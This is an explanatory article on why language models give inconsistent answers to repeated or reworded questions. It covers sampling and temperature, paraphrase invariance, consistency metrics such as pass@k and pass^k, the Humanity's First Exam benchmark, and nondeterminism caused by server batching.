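# Inconsistent answers from language models to repeated and reworded reasoning questions

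## What does it mean for a language model to be inconsistent?

A language model is a computer program that predicts and writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model is inconsistent when it treats questions differently even though it should treat them the same way. Someone who asks twice whether a contract allows subletting, in the same words or slightly different ones, may get a yes and then a no. Inconsistency is harder to see when a model is asked to reason from a document but answers one question strictly from the document and a very similar one from what it learned in training.

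Researchers do not agree on a definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that many researchers define the term to suit their own project, while some never define it. Knowing how a model arrives at an answer clears up part of the confusion.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

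A language model answers a question using the same loop. Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The software first assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers: instructions (some written by the company and hidden from the user), any documents, and the question. It splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through the layers of a neural network. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, with "Charles" presumably near the top. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it produces a special token that ends the answer.

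A run is one answer generated from one prompt in a fresh conversation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token. If it instead draws in proportion to the four probabilities above, two runs will start with the same word only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33).

The probabilities depend on both the prompt and the weights, which are the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers have the model guess the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust the weights after its mistakes. A model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" has learned a fact about her. A model's background knowledge consists of the facts it can state without finding them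 in the prompt. *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (Kassner, 2025) describes these facts as spread diffusely through the weights, which makes them hard to access, interpret or control.

Text supplied in the prompt, such as a lease or a medical record, affects the model's calculations only while the conversation lasts and does not change its weights. But supplied text and background knowledge both affect the same set of probabilities, and the loop that generates tokens has no separate step that records which of them a token came from or decides which should prevail when they disagree.

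Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred the coffee beans. The model generates its reasoning in the same loop as its answer, computing each token from the text so far, so a different early step can lead a second run to a different conclusion.

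### Three kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of inconsistency is when a model gives two different answers to an identical prompt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word "consistency" only for this kind. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, and ask whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.

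Rabanser and colleagues treat different answers to equivalent wordings as a separate matter, which they classify under "robustness". In their example, a customer service agent handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the same distinction, because an agent can be steady on a fixed instruction but unreliable when users paraphrase it. Most of the literature on paraphrase, however, also calls its subject "consistency". Setting the temperature to zero removes the chance in picking tokens, so repeated runs should largely agree, but it does not ensure that the model gives two wordings the same answer.

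In reasoning tasks, a model may also answer one question strictly from the supplied text and a similar one from background knowledge. Because these are different questions, their right answers may differ, but the model should use the same rule to decide which source takes priority. The closest term in the survey by Novikova and colleagues is "norm inconsistency", which comes from work on high-risk uses of models and refers to a model applying different norms in similar situations.

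### The invariance requirement

For rewording, the requirement fits on one line. Write x for a prompt, f(x) for the model's answer, and T for a change to the prompt that preserves its meaning. Then

f(x) = f(T(x)).

The equals sign means that two answers have the same content, even if they are written differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. A model's answers about someone's birthplace are compatible if it names a city in reply to one wording and that city's country in reply to another, but incompatible if it names two different cities.

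The formula also assumes that each prompt has one answer. When a prompt is repeated, T changes nothing and the requirement becomes f(x) = f(x), which every mathematical function satisfies. If a model gives two answers to the same prompt, its answer must therefore depend on more than the prompt, either chance or something in the system running the model. Faghih and colleagues remove the randomness so that they can attribute differences between wordings to the model rather than to random sampling.

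A related rule is that if a change in wording reverses a question's meaning, the answer should reverse too. Kassner found that early models readily produced both "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly".

### When a different answer is no fault

The requirement applies only if T preserves meaning, and a paraphrase can easily change it. "Must the landlord heat the flat?" is a question about a duty, while "Should the landlord heat the flat?" can be a request for advice, so a model that answers no to one and yes to the other may be right both times. Faghih and colleagues call this problem "meaning drift". They object that earlier studies often generated paraphrases without rigorous checks, which leaves it unclear whether the model or the paraphrase caused the inconsistent answers.

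Their own procedure is an example of a serious check. They had a language model write the paraphrases and dropped those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A model acting as judge then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a second program checked that each wording implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement on whether the two questions asked the same thing. That is good, but some paraphrases may still have changed the question slightly, which matters most where a study finds that only a few percent of answers changed.

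Other questions have more than one acceptable answer. A model asked to name a country that borders Greece may say Albania once and Bulgaria the next time, and both are correct. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) leaves such questions out of its measure of consistency for this reason. Users may also want variety in summaries or stories. Novikova and colleagues suggest that varying answers can even prompt people to think critically and check what they get, although a person who asks only once won't see the variation.

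### An early test, and the difference between consistent and correct

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models give the same fact when a sentence is reworded. Its test set, ParaRel, contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. The researchers filled in a name, left a blank for the answer, and compared how a model completed different wordings of the same sentence. For example, a model should name the same television network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___".

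The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small by present standards and were built to fill in blanks rather than to write from left to right. The researchers made the task easier by limiting the models to a list of candidates of the right type, but even the best model, the large version of BERT, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of the pairs of wordings. The figure varied by relation, from 44% for ownership to 92% for capital cities.

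Matching answers did not have to be true. Elazar and colleagues treated correctness as a separate property and measured it separately, and their examples from the large BERT model cover all four combinations:

| Fact asked for | Answers to three wordings | True answer | Consistent? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Cardiff | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yahoo | Yes | No |
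| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Amsterdam | No | On the first wording only |
| Developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | Apple | No | No |

When a question has only one right answer, a model that answers inconsistently must get some wordings wrong. "Inconsistent but correct", as in the row for Pauw, can therefore only mean correct on the wording that was tested. A test that used only that wording would have counted Pauw's birthplace among the facts the model had learned. Across the whole set, large BERT was right on 48.1% of facts in the standard wording, but on 29.5% when Elazar and colleagues required the right answer to every wording.

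Perfect consistency is also easy to achieve. As a baseline, the researchers included a rule that always gives the most common answer for the relation, whatever the question. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. They then trained a smaller BERT to give matching answers across paraphrases. Without continuing its ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. With both kinds of training, consistency rose to only 64.0%, but accuracy increased slightly to 47.4%.

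Accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated in the unmodified models (between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on the model). But consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. When a question has only one correct answer, two conflicting answers can't both be right, but two matching answers may both be wrong.

### A lease with a definition, and one without

Checking whether a model's answers match does not test whether it chooses consistently between supplied text and background knowledge. In an invented example, two tenants in a northern country each ask whether their landlord owes them heating on 10 October.

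The first lease defines "winter" as 1 October to 30 April and requires the landlord to heat the building in winter. Under that definition, the landlord must provide heat in early October, although the ordinary meaning of "winter" excludes it. The definition should take precedence because the parties to a contract can agree to use a word in a special sense, and these two did. The second lease has the same heating clause but doesn't define "winter". The ordinary meaning is then the best guide left, so the landlord doesn't have to provide heat in early October (leaving aside any housing law that sets its own dates).

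A good reader says yes to the first tenant and no to the second, and can point to the clause that made the difference. Both the answer and its source have changed, but this doesn't violate the invariance requirement, because deleting a definition changes what the lease means. A model that told both tenants no would seem more consistent but would be wrong about the first.

To detect a switch made without a reason, we need cases that are alike in everything that affects which source the model should use. Suppose a third lease defines "night" as 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. and forbids drilling at night, and the tenant wants to drill at 8:30 on a bright June evening. The definition applies here for the same reason it applied in the first lease. If a model applies the definition of "winter" but allows the drilling because it is still light outside, it has switched from the text to background knowledge, and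 no difference between the two leases justifies the switch. We can tell that the model has no settled rule only by comparing its mistake about drilling with its answer about heating.

To write this condition in symbols, let s(x) be the source on which the answer to x is based. Then s(x) should equal s(y) whenever x and y provide the same reasons for preferring one source to the other. This condition is harder to test than f(x) = f(T(x)) because a yes or no alone does not reveal the source. A tester can infer the source only from cases like these leases, in which the text and background knowledge lead to opposite answers.

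## How is inconsistency measured, and how do the best models score?

Testers usually ask a language model each question once, in one wording, and report the percentage of correct answers. That percentage can't show inconsistency, because detecting it takes at least two answers to the same question. To measure inconsistency, testers repeat or reword each question and combine the answers into a score. The same model can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on how they combine the answers.

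### Measures for reworded questions

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases. In this invented example, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Share correct | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/5 | 0 |
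| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/5 | 0 |

The measures below follow the definitions of Faghih and colleagues. For each question, y is the result on the original wording, a is the share of all five wordings the model got right, and v is the majority result.

| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | mean of y | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 50% |
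| Average accuracy over wordings | mean of a | (1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 50% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | mean of v | (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 50% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions with y ≠ v | B and C: 50% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | share with v = 0 among questions with y = 1 | B out of A and B: 50% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | share with v = 1 among questions with y = 0 | C out of C and D: 50% |
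| At least two different answers | share with 0 < a < 1 | B and C: 50% |
| Correct at least once | share with a > 0 | A, B and C: 75% |
| Correct every time | share with a = 1 | A: 25% |
| Entropy | mean of −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer | (0 + 0.97 + 0.97 + 0)/4 = 0.49 bits |

All three accuracies are 50%, so someone who saw only those would conclude that rewording makes no difference to this model. In fact the majority result differs from the original one on half the questions. The model loses question B and gains question C, and in a comparison of accuracies the two changes cancel. In the mismatch rate they add up:

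majority-vote accuracy − original accuracy = gains − losses = 25% − 25% = 0

mismatch rate = gains + losses = 25% + 25% = 50%

Faghih and colleagues found a model whose accuracy was the same on the original wording and by majority vote, although its mismatch rate was 23%.

When a model has passed a test in one wording, the right-to-wrong flip rate gives the chance that most other wordings would have produced a wrong answer. "Correct every time" is stricter, but it counts consistently wrong answers as failures along with inconsistent ones. For example, the model fails question D by this measure because it gets the question wrong every time. Subtracting the "every time" score from the "at least once" score (75% − 25% in the example) leaves out such questions.

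Faghih and colleagues use how often a model is right at least once to estimate what it knows but cannot always retrieve. This is reasonable for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare. But on a four-option multiple-choice question, guessing at random and independently on each of five wordings gives a 76% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75⁵).

Entropy depends on how evenly the answers split. It is zero when all answers agree, 0.72 bits for a four-to-one split and 0.97 bits for three to two. Entropy also depends on what counts as a different answer. If the model gave five different wrong numbers to question D, the entropy would be zero if the tester recorded only right or wrong, but 2.32 bits if the tester recorded the numbers themselves. Faghih and colleagues calculated entropy both ways for mathematics questions and found that models with stable right-or-wrong results still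 varied in the numbers they gave.

Researchers need other measures to find out whether a model based its answer on the supplied text or on background knowledge. These measures use matched pairs of questions, or compare arguments that have plausible conclusions with arguments that have implausible ones.

### Correct once in k runs, or in all of them

When testers repeat a prompt instead of rewording it, they usually report pass@k or pass^k. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) trace the standard way of estimating pass@k to Chen and colleagues, who tested models that write programs, and pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who wanted to know how reliably agents repeat a success.

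If a model has the same chance p of a correct answer in every run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on each of four independent runs, the chance that at least one answer is correct (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, and the chance that all four are correct (pass^4) is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The model therefore makes at least one mistake in four tries about a third of the time.

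Which figure matters depends on what happens to a wrong answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, recommend the at-least-once figure where errors are easy to detect and the model can try again, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. They recommend the every-time figure where errors may go unnoticed or where other software acts on the answer automatically. The every-time figure is therefore the relevant one for a person who asks a chatbot about a lease and cannot check the reply.

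In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate both figures from a limited number of runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual formulas for n runs of which c succeeded, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets five of six runs right. There are 15 ways to pick four of those runs, and five of them contain only correct runs, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group of four contains at least one correct run, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. The formulas also require that earlier runs don't affect later ones. This fails if, for example, an agent cancels a real booking in its first run, because the second run then has no booking to cancel.

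### When questions differ in difficulty

The formula p^k is right for a single question with a known p. It misleads when someone applies it to the average score on a whole benchmark (a standard set of test questions), because a model finds some questions much harder than others. Here are three invented models, each with an average of 90%:

| Chance of a correct answer | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
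|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 1.0 on half the questions, 0.8 on the other half | 90% | 99.92% | 70.5% |
| 1.0 on nine questions in ten, 0 on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The third model is perfectly consistent. It always fails the same questions, so retrying gains nothing and repetition costs nothing.

The error can be large. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent has a 0.2 chance of success on three quarters of its tasks and a 0.8 chance on the rest, for an average of 0.35. Raising 0.35 to the fourth power gives an estimate that the agent succeeds four times in a row on 1.5% of tasks. The true figure is 10.4%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks.

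Pass^k lies between the average success rate raised to the power k and the average itself. In an example from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a financial company's refund agent succeeded on 72% of single attempts in testing. From this number alone, its chance of handling a typical refund correctly five times out of five could be anywhere from 19% to 72%. Only repeated runs on the same tasks can narrow that range.

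The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model had the higher score when a question counted as correct if at least one of its five wordings was answered correctly, and the other had the higher score when all five had to be. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's small open model Llama on a general knowledge test. Their averages differed by at most 0.1 points, but the older version scored 10.0 points higher on "all five" and 9.3 points lower on "at least one".

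### What a sound test needs

A test of rewording needs paraphrases that keep the original question's meaning. In the earlier study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini judged its own paraphrases. In their later study, they used two other models as judges, and human annotators agreed with the result on 97–98% of pairs. The remaining 2–3% still matters for stricter measures such as "correct every time", because a single faulty paraphrase can make a question fail, though it rarely changes a majority vote. If 2.5% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had eight of them, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.975⁸). This estimate is pessimistic, since some disagreements are the annotators' mistakes and a small shift in meaning often leaves the right answer unchanged.

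The number of wordings also affects these scores. Each extra wording can only lower the "correct every time" score and raise the "correct at least once" score, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of wordings.

Testers also need to run each wording more than once. If a model gives different answers to two wordings in one run each, the cause may be the wording or chance. To separate the two, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and ran every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. When Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, answered questions about common misconceptions, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time for two runs of the same wording, and 17.2% of the time for two different wordings. Without the repeat runs, testers might have attributed the whole 17.2% to wording. Correctness varied more between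 wordings than within them in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and the exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right.

In the same experiment, models were less likely to get all five attempts right when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. The difference was 0.5 to 11.3 points. A pass^k score from a single fixed prompt therefore likely overstates how reliably a model answers people who phrase questions in their own way.

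A further requirement is enough questions. Milletarì and Kundu derive how much an average score varies by chance when a tester draws M questions from a larger population and runs each n times:

variance = (T + R/n)/M

Here T is the variance of the success chance between questions, and R is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects chance within a question. More runs shrink only the second term. For a model with a chance of 1.0 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, T is 0.01 and R is 0.08. The 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true average in about 95% of repetitions of the test) then has these margins:

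| Questions | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

To estimate an average score, it is better to use 1,000 runs on new questions than on repeats. A test of consistency also needs repeats, because it can't detect changes in a model's answers without them, but many tests don't include both. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), related work often reports only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely gives the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more runs don't help if the questions are unlike the ones people actually ask.

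Finally, the scoring has to recognise the same answer in different formats. If a model replies "B" to one wording and "The answer is (b)" to another, a program that looks for a lone capital letter will wrongly count this as a changed answer. Some researchers think such errors explain a good part of the reported sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues used a separate method for each type of question, including a program to check whether two mathematical expressions are equal and a panel of models to judge free-text answers. Such a panel can also make mistakes, so it helps if people check a sample of its verdicts.

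### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that combines repeat runs with variations of each question. The researchers gave 544 elementary prompts to 18 models. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

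Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts showing simple mistakes by new models. From these and other sources, they built a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted it by the narrow ability each prompt tested, 23 in all. For each ability they wrote new "seed" prompts that could not have been in any model's training data. Each seed had to test one ability, be easy to explain, and be solvable with common sense or ordinary perception. A failure also had to look absurd for such a capable model, a criterion the researchers call "shock value".

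Between May and June 2026, the researchers also ran each candidate prompt four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a prompt only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, a condition that matters a great deal for the results. In all, 321 seeds met the criteria.

Humanity's First Exam has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The variations are therefore not always paraphrases, and their right answers may differ, so the exam yields no mismatch rate. Its main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each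 prompt. The researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code execution.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They all scored 100% on family pass@4, which counts a success in any of the repeated attempts, but their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

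OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on family pass^4. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Faisal also reports family scores of 80.5% for Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest model.

Astra's two scores illustrate how families differ in difficulty. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It got all 16 right in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. In the families it failed, it got between four and five of the 16 answers wrong on average.

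Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model that scores 96–98% on single tries could still fail most tasks with many steps, because the errors compound. This holds for a chain of unrelated steps. At 97% per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under half. Astra's results suggest that errors compound much more slowly when a model answers the same question repeatedly, or close variants of it.

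Reporting scores to a decimal place makes the order of closely ranked models look more certain than it is. Kelly and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing families of prompts at random from the 136. Families are the right unit to sample because a model's answers to prompts in the same family tend to be right or wrong together. With so few families, the margin of error around a score of 92.4% could be as much as four or five percentage points.

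### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

The exam kept only seeds that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliably the best models answer simple questions in general. If each of the five models in the selection panel gets a question wrong in 10% of runs, there is an 88% chance of at least one error in the 20 trial runs. That chance falls to 18% for an error rate of 1%, and to 2% for an error rate of 0.1%. The filter therefore removed most of the questions that models almost never miss, which may well be most of what people ask. On an unfiltered set of easy questions, family pass^4 would presumably be higher and the gap to family pass@4 smaller, but this exam does not show by how much.

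The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, a set built from the panel's failures is slightly harder for the successors of the Google and Anthropic models. OpenAI's lead may still be real. The panel results would settle the question, but the headline scores do not break them down by company.

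Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters solved every seed in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The fair comparison is with the top models' single-attempt scores, which were higher, at 96–98%. A person answering 16 questions would also make occasional mistakes, so a model's failure to get all 16 right doesn't by itself show that it performs worse than a person.

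The exam shows that the best models of late 2026 still make intermittent mistakes on some questions that most people find easy, and that single-try scores understate this. The finding is unlikely to be just an effect of the filter, since the best models were not on the selection panel and still failed some of the families.

Most of these mistakes, however, came from misreading images rather than from reasoning about text. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, with 31% due to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. Perception errors can only occur on prompts with images, so the text-only prompts, which made up 42% of the exam, produced at most 27% of the wrong answers. A model was thus at most about half as likely to err on a text prompt as on one with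 an image. Extra reasoning before the answer also helped far more on text and symbols than on images.

Two groups of text prompts come close to testing whether a model keeps to what the prompt specifies. Eight families require it to manipulate symbols strictly by a rule and ignore their meaning, and 13 require it to follow instructions that go against its usual way of writing. Together they make up 15% of the exam. Causal and counterfactual reasoning, in which a model may have to reason from an assumption known to be false, has only two families, so a single failure would halve the score for that category.

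## Why does the same prompt get different answers?

Two runs of the same prompt can differ because the program picks tokens partly at random. They can also differ with that randomness switched off, because the arithmetic on a shared server doesn't always come out exactly the same. In a chat app, the company may also have changed the system between the two questions. Repeating a question within one conversation changes the prompt itself, because the prompt now includes the first answer.

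### Sampling and temperature

The last layer of the network gives every possible next token a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, token i has the score yᵢ, T is the temperature, and the probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

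where the sum covers all the tokens the model knows. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores. A token that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 (e¹), 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 (e²), and 148 times as likely at 0.2 (e⁵).

Suppose a model is about to say whether a lease allows subletting, and only three first tokens have a real chance:

| First token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
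|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| "No" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| "That" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| *Chance that one of two runs starts with "Yes" and the other with "No"* | | 33% | 20% | 1.3% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score.

The model and the scores it gives each answer stay the same between runs. "Yes" scores higher, but the model can still output "No", which is why taking a vote over several runs can help.

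Low temperatures help less when a model writes out long reasoning. If the program picks the most likely token 99.9% of the time, it will pick a different one at least once in 39% of 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and in 99% of 5,000-token answers. Most of these changes are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but a few affect which fact or clause the model writes about next.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Klein and Arora (2025) measured how much scores vary from run to run. They compared eleven reasoning strategies, which are methods for getting a model to solve a problem, and ran each one ten times per task. Some strategies only ask the model the question, while others have it search through many partial solutions. The tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming, science questions and sonnets. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, although the results table labels it GPT-4.1.

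Two of the strategies had the same average score, 25.0. Reflexion, in which the model criticises its failed attempt and tries again, had a margin of error of ±1.1. Depth-first Tree of Thoughts, in which the model follows one line of partial solutions until it gets stuck and then backs up, had a margin of ±4.5. If these margins describe the average of ten runs, single runs vary about three times as much (√10 ≈ 3.2). A researcher who ran each strategy once could easily have concluded that one was much better than the other.

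The later conference version of *ReasonBENCH* covers ten strategies, six benchmarks and ten reasoning models. Differences between runs were often large enough to change which model or strategy ranked higher. Larger models performed better and were more consistent between runs than smaller models from the same family. Longer reasoning mainly raised the cost, with no statistically significant gain in quality.

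Potamitis and colleagues attribute the variation to random token choice. But GPT-4.1-Nano runs on its developer's servers, where answers can also vary for another reason, and ten repeated runs can't distinguish between the two causes.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add can affect the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4:

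(a + b) + c = 100 + 0.4 = 100

a + (b + c) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 disappears in rounding. In the second, the two small numbers add up to a number large enough not to be rounded away. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

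A language model computes each score from sums with thousands of terms. The order of addition changes because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits a long sum into blocks. A user's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other users' requests the server is handling at that moment, but not on the text of those requests.

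In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a language model's output varies mainly because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The lab adds that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. Many engineers had instead blamed the way graphics chips run thousands of calculations in parallel. If a chip added up the results in whatever order they finished, the total would vary at random. But according to the lab, a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

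The differences in the scores are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. For example, the lease from earlier defines "winter" as 1 October to 30 April. The model might write "In this lease, winter" and then have two best next tokens, "means", with a score of 14.2031, and "usually", with 14.2030. A change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order. After "means", the model will probably quote the definition and conclude that the landlord must heat the flat on 10 October. After "usually", it may write that winter begins in December and conclude the opposite.

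Atil and colleagues had measured the effect in 2024, before its cause was clear. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed. Their results for GPT-4o, then one of the best models, include these (each prompt also contained a few solved examples):

| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs | Right at least once | Right every time |
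|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering three objects by logic | 99.6% | 36.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% | 89.0% | 57.8% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |

On 44% of college mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right in some runs and wrong in others, at a setting that many users expect to give the same answer every time. Overall accuracy varied much less, by at most about 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

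Some of the changed answers may be scoring errors, since Atil and colleagues caution that their program for extracting answers relied on many fixed rules. They also found that repeated runs of the same prompt matched less often when the answers were longer. This fits the explanation above, because a longer answer has more places where two tokens can nearly tie. But it may also be that harder questions get longer answers.

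Another experiment suggested that the variation came from the servers. On a hosted service, Llama-3 8B, a small open model, gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of the college mathematics questions. When Atil and colleagues ran the model on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding it up, its output was the same every time. They could only speculate about which technique was responsible.

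Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by removing the suspected cause. It rewrote the main operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) to always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, an approach called batch-invariant computation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard software and only one with the new version. The lab released its code, and LMSYS built on it to offer repeatable output in SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers.

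The variation disappeared when the effect of batching was removed, which is strong evidence that batching was the main cause in that setup. However, although the 80 outputs were all worded differently, many of them may have meant the same thing. Batch-invariant computation is also probably slower, because servers vary the order of addition to keep their chips busy. Only a server's operator can switch it on, so someone using a commercial chatbot can't. With it on, the model will always choose the same word when "means" and "usually" are almost tied, but that word may be wrong.

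### When the system behind the app changes

Someone who types the same words into a chat app on two different days may reach a different model or send it a different prompt. The company may have updated the model's weights without changing its name, or the app may send some questions to a cheaper model and others to a stronger one. The prompt can change because many apps add notes from the user's earlier conversations, and an app that searches the web adds whatever pages it finds that day. In these cases, either f or x in the requirement f(x) = f(x) has changed without the user seeing it.

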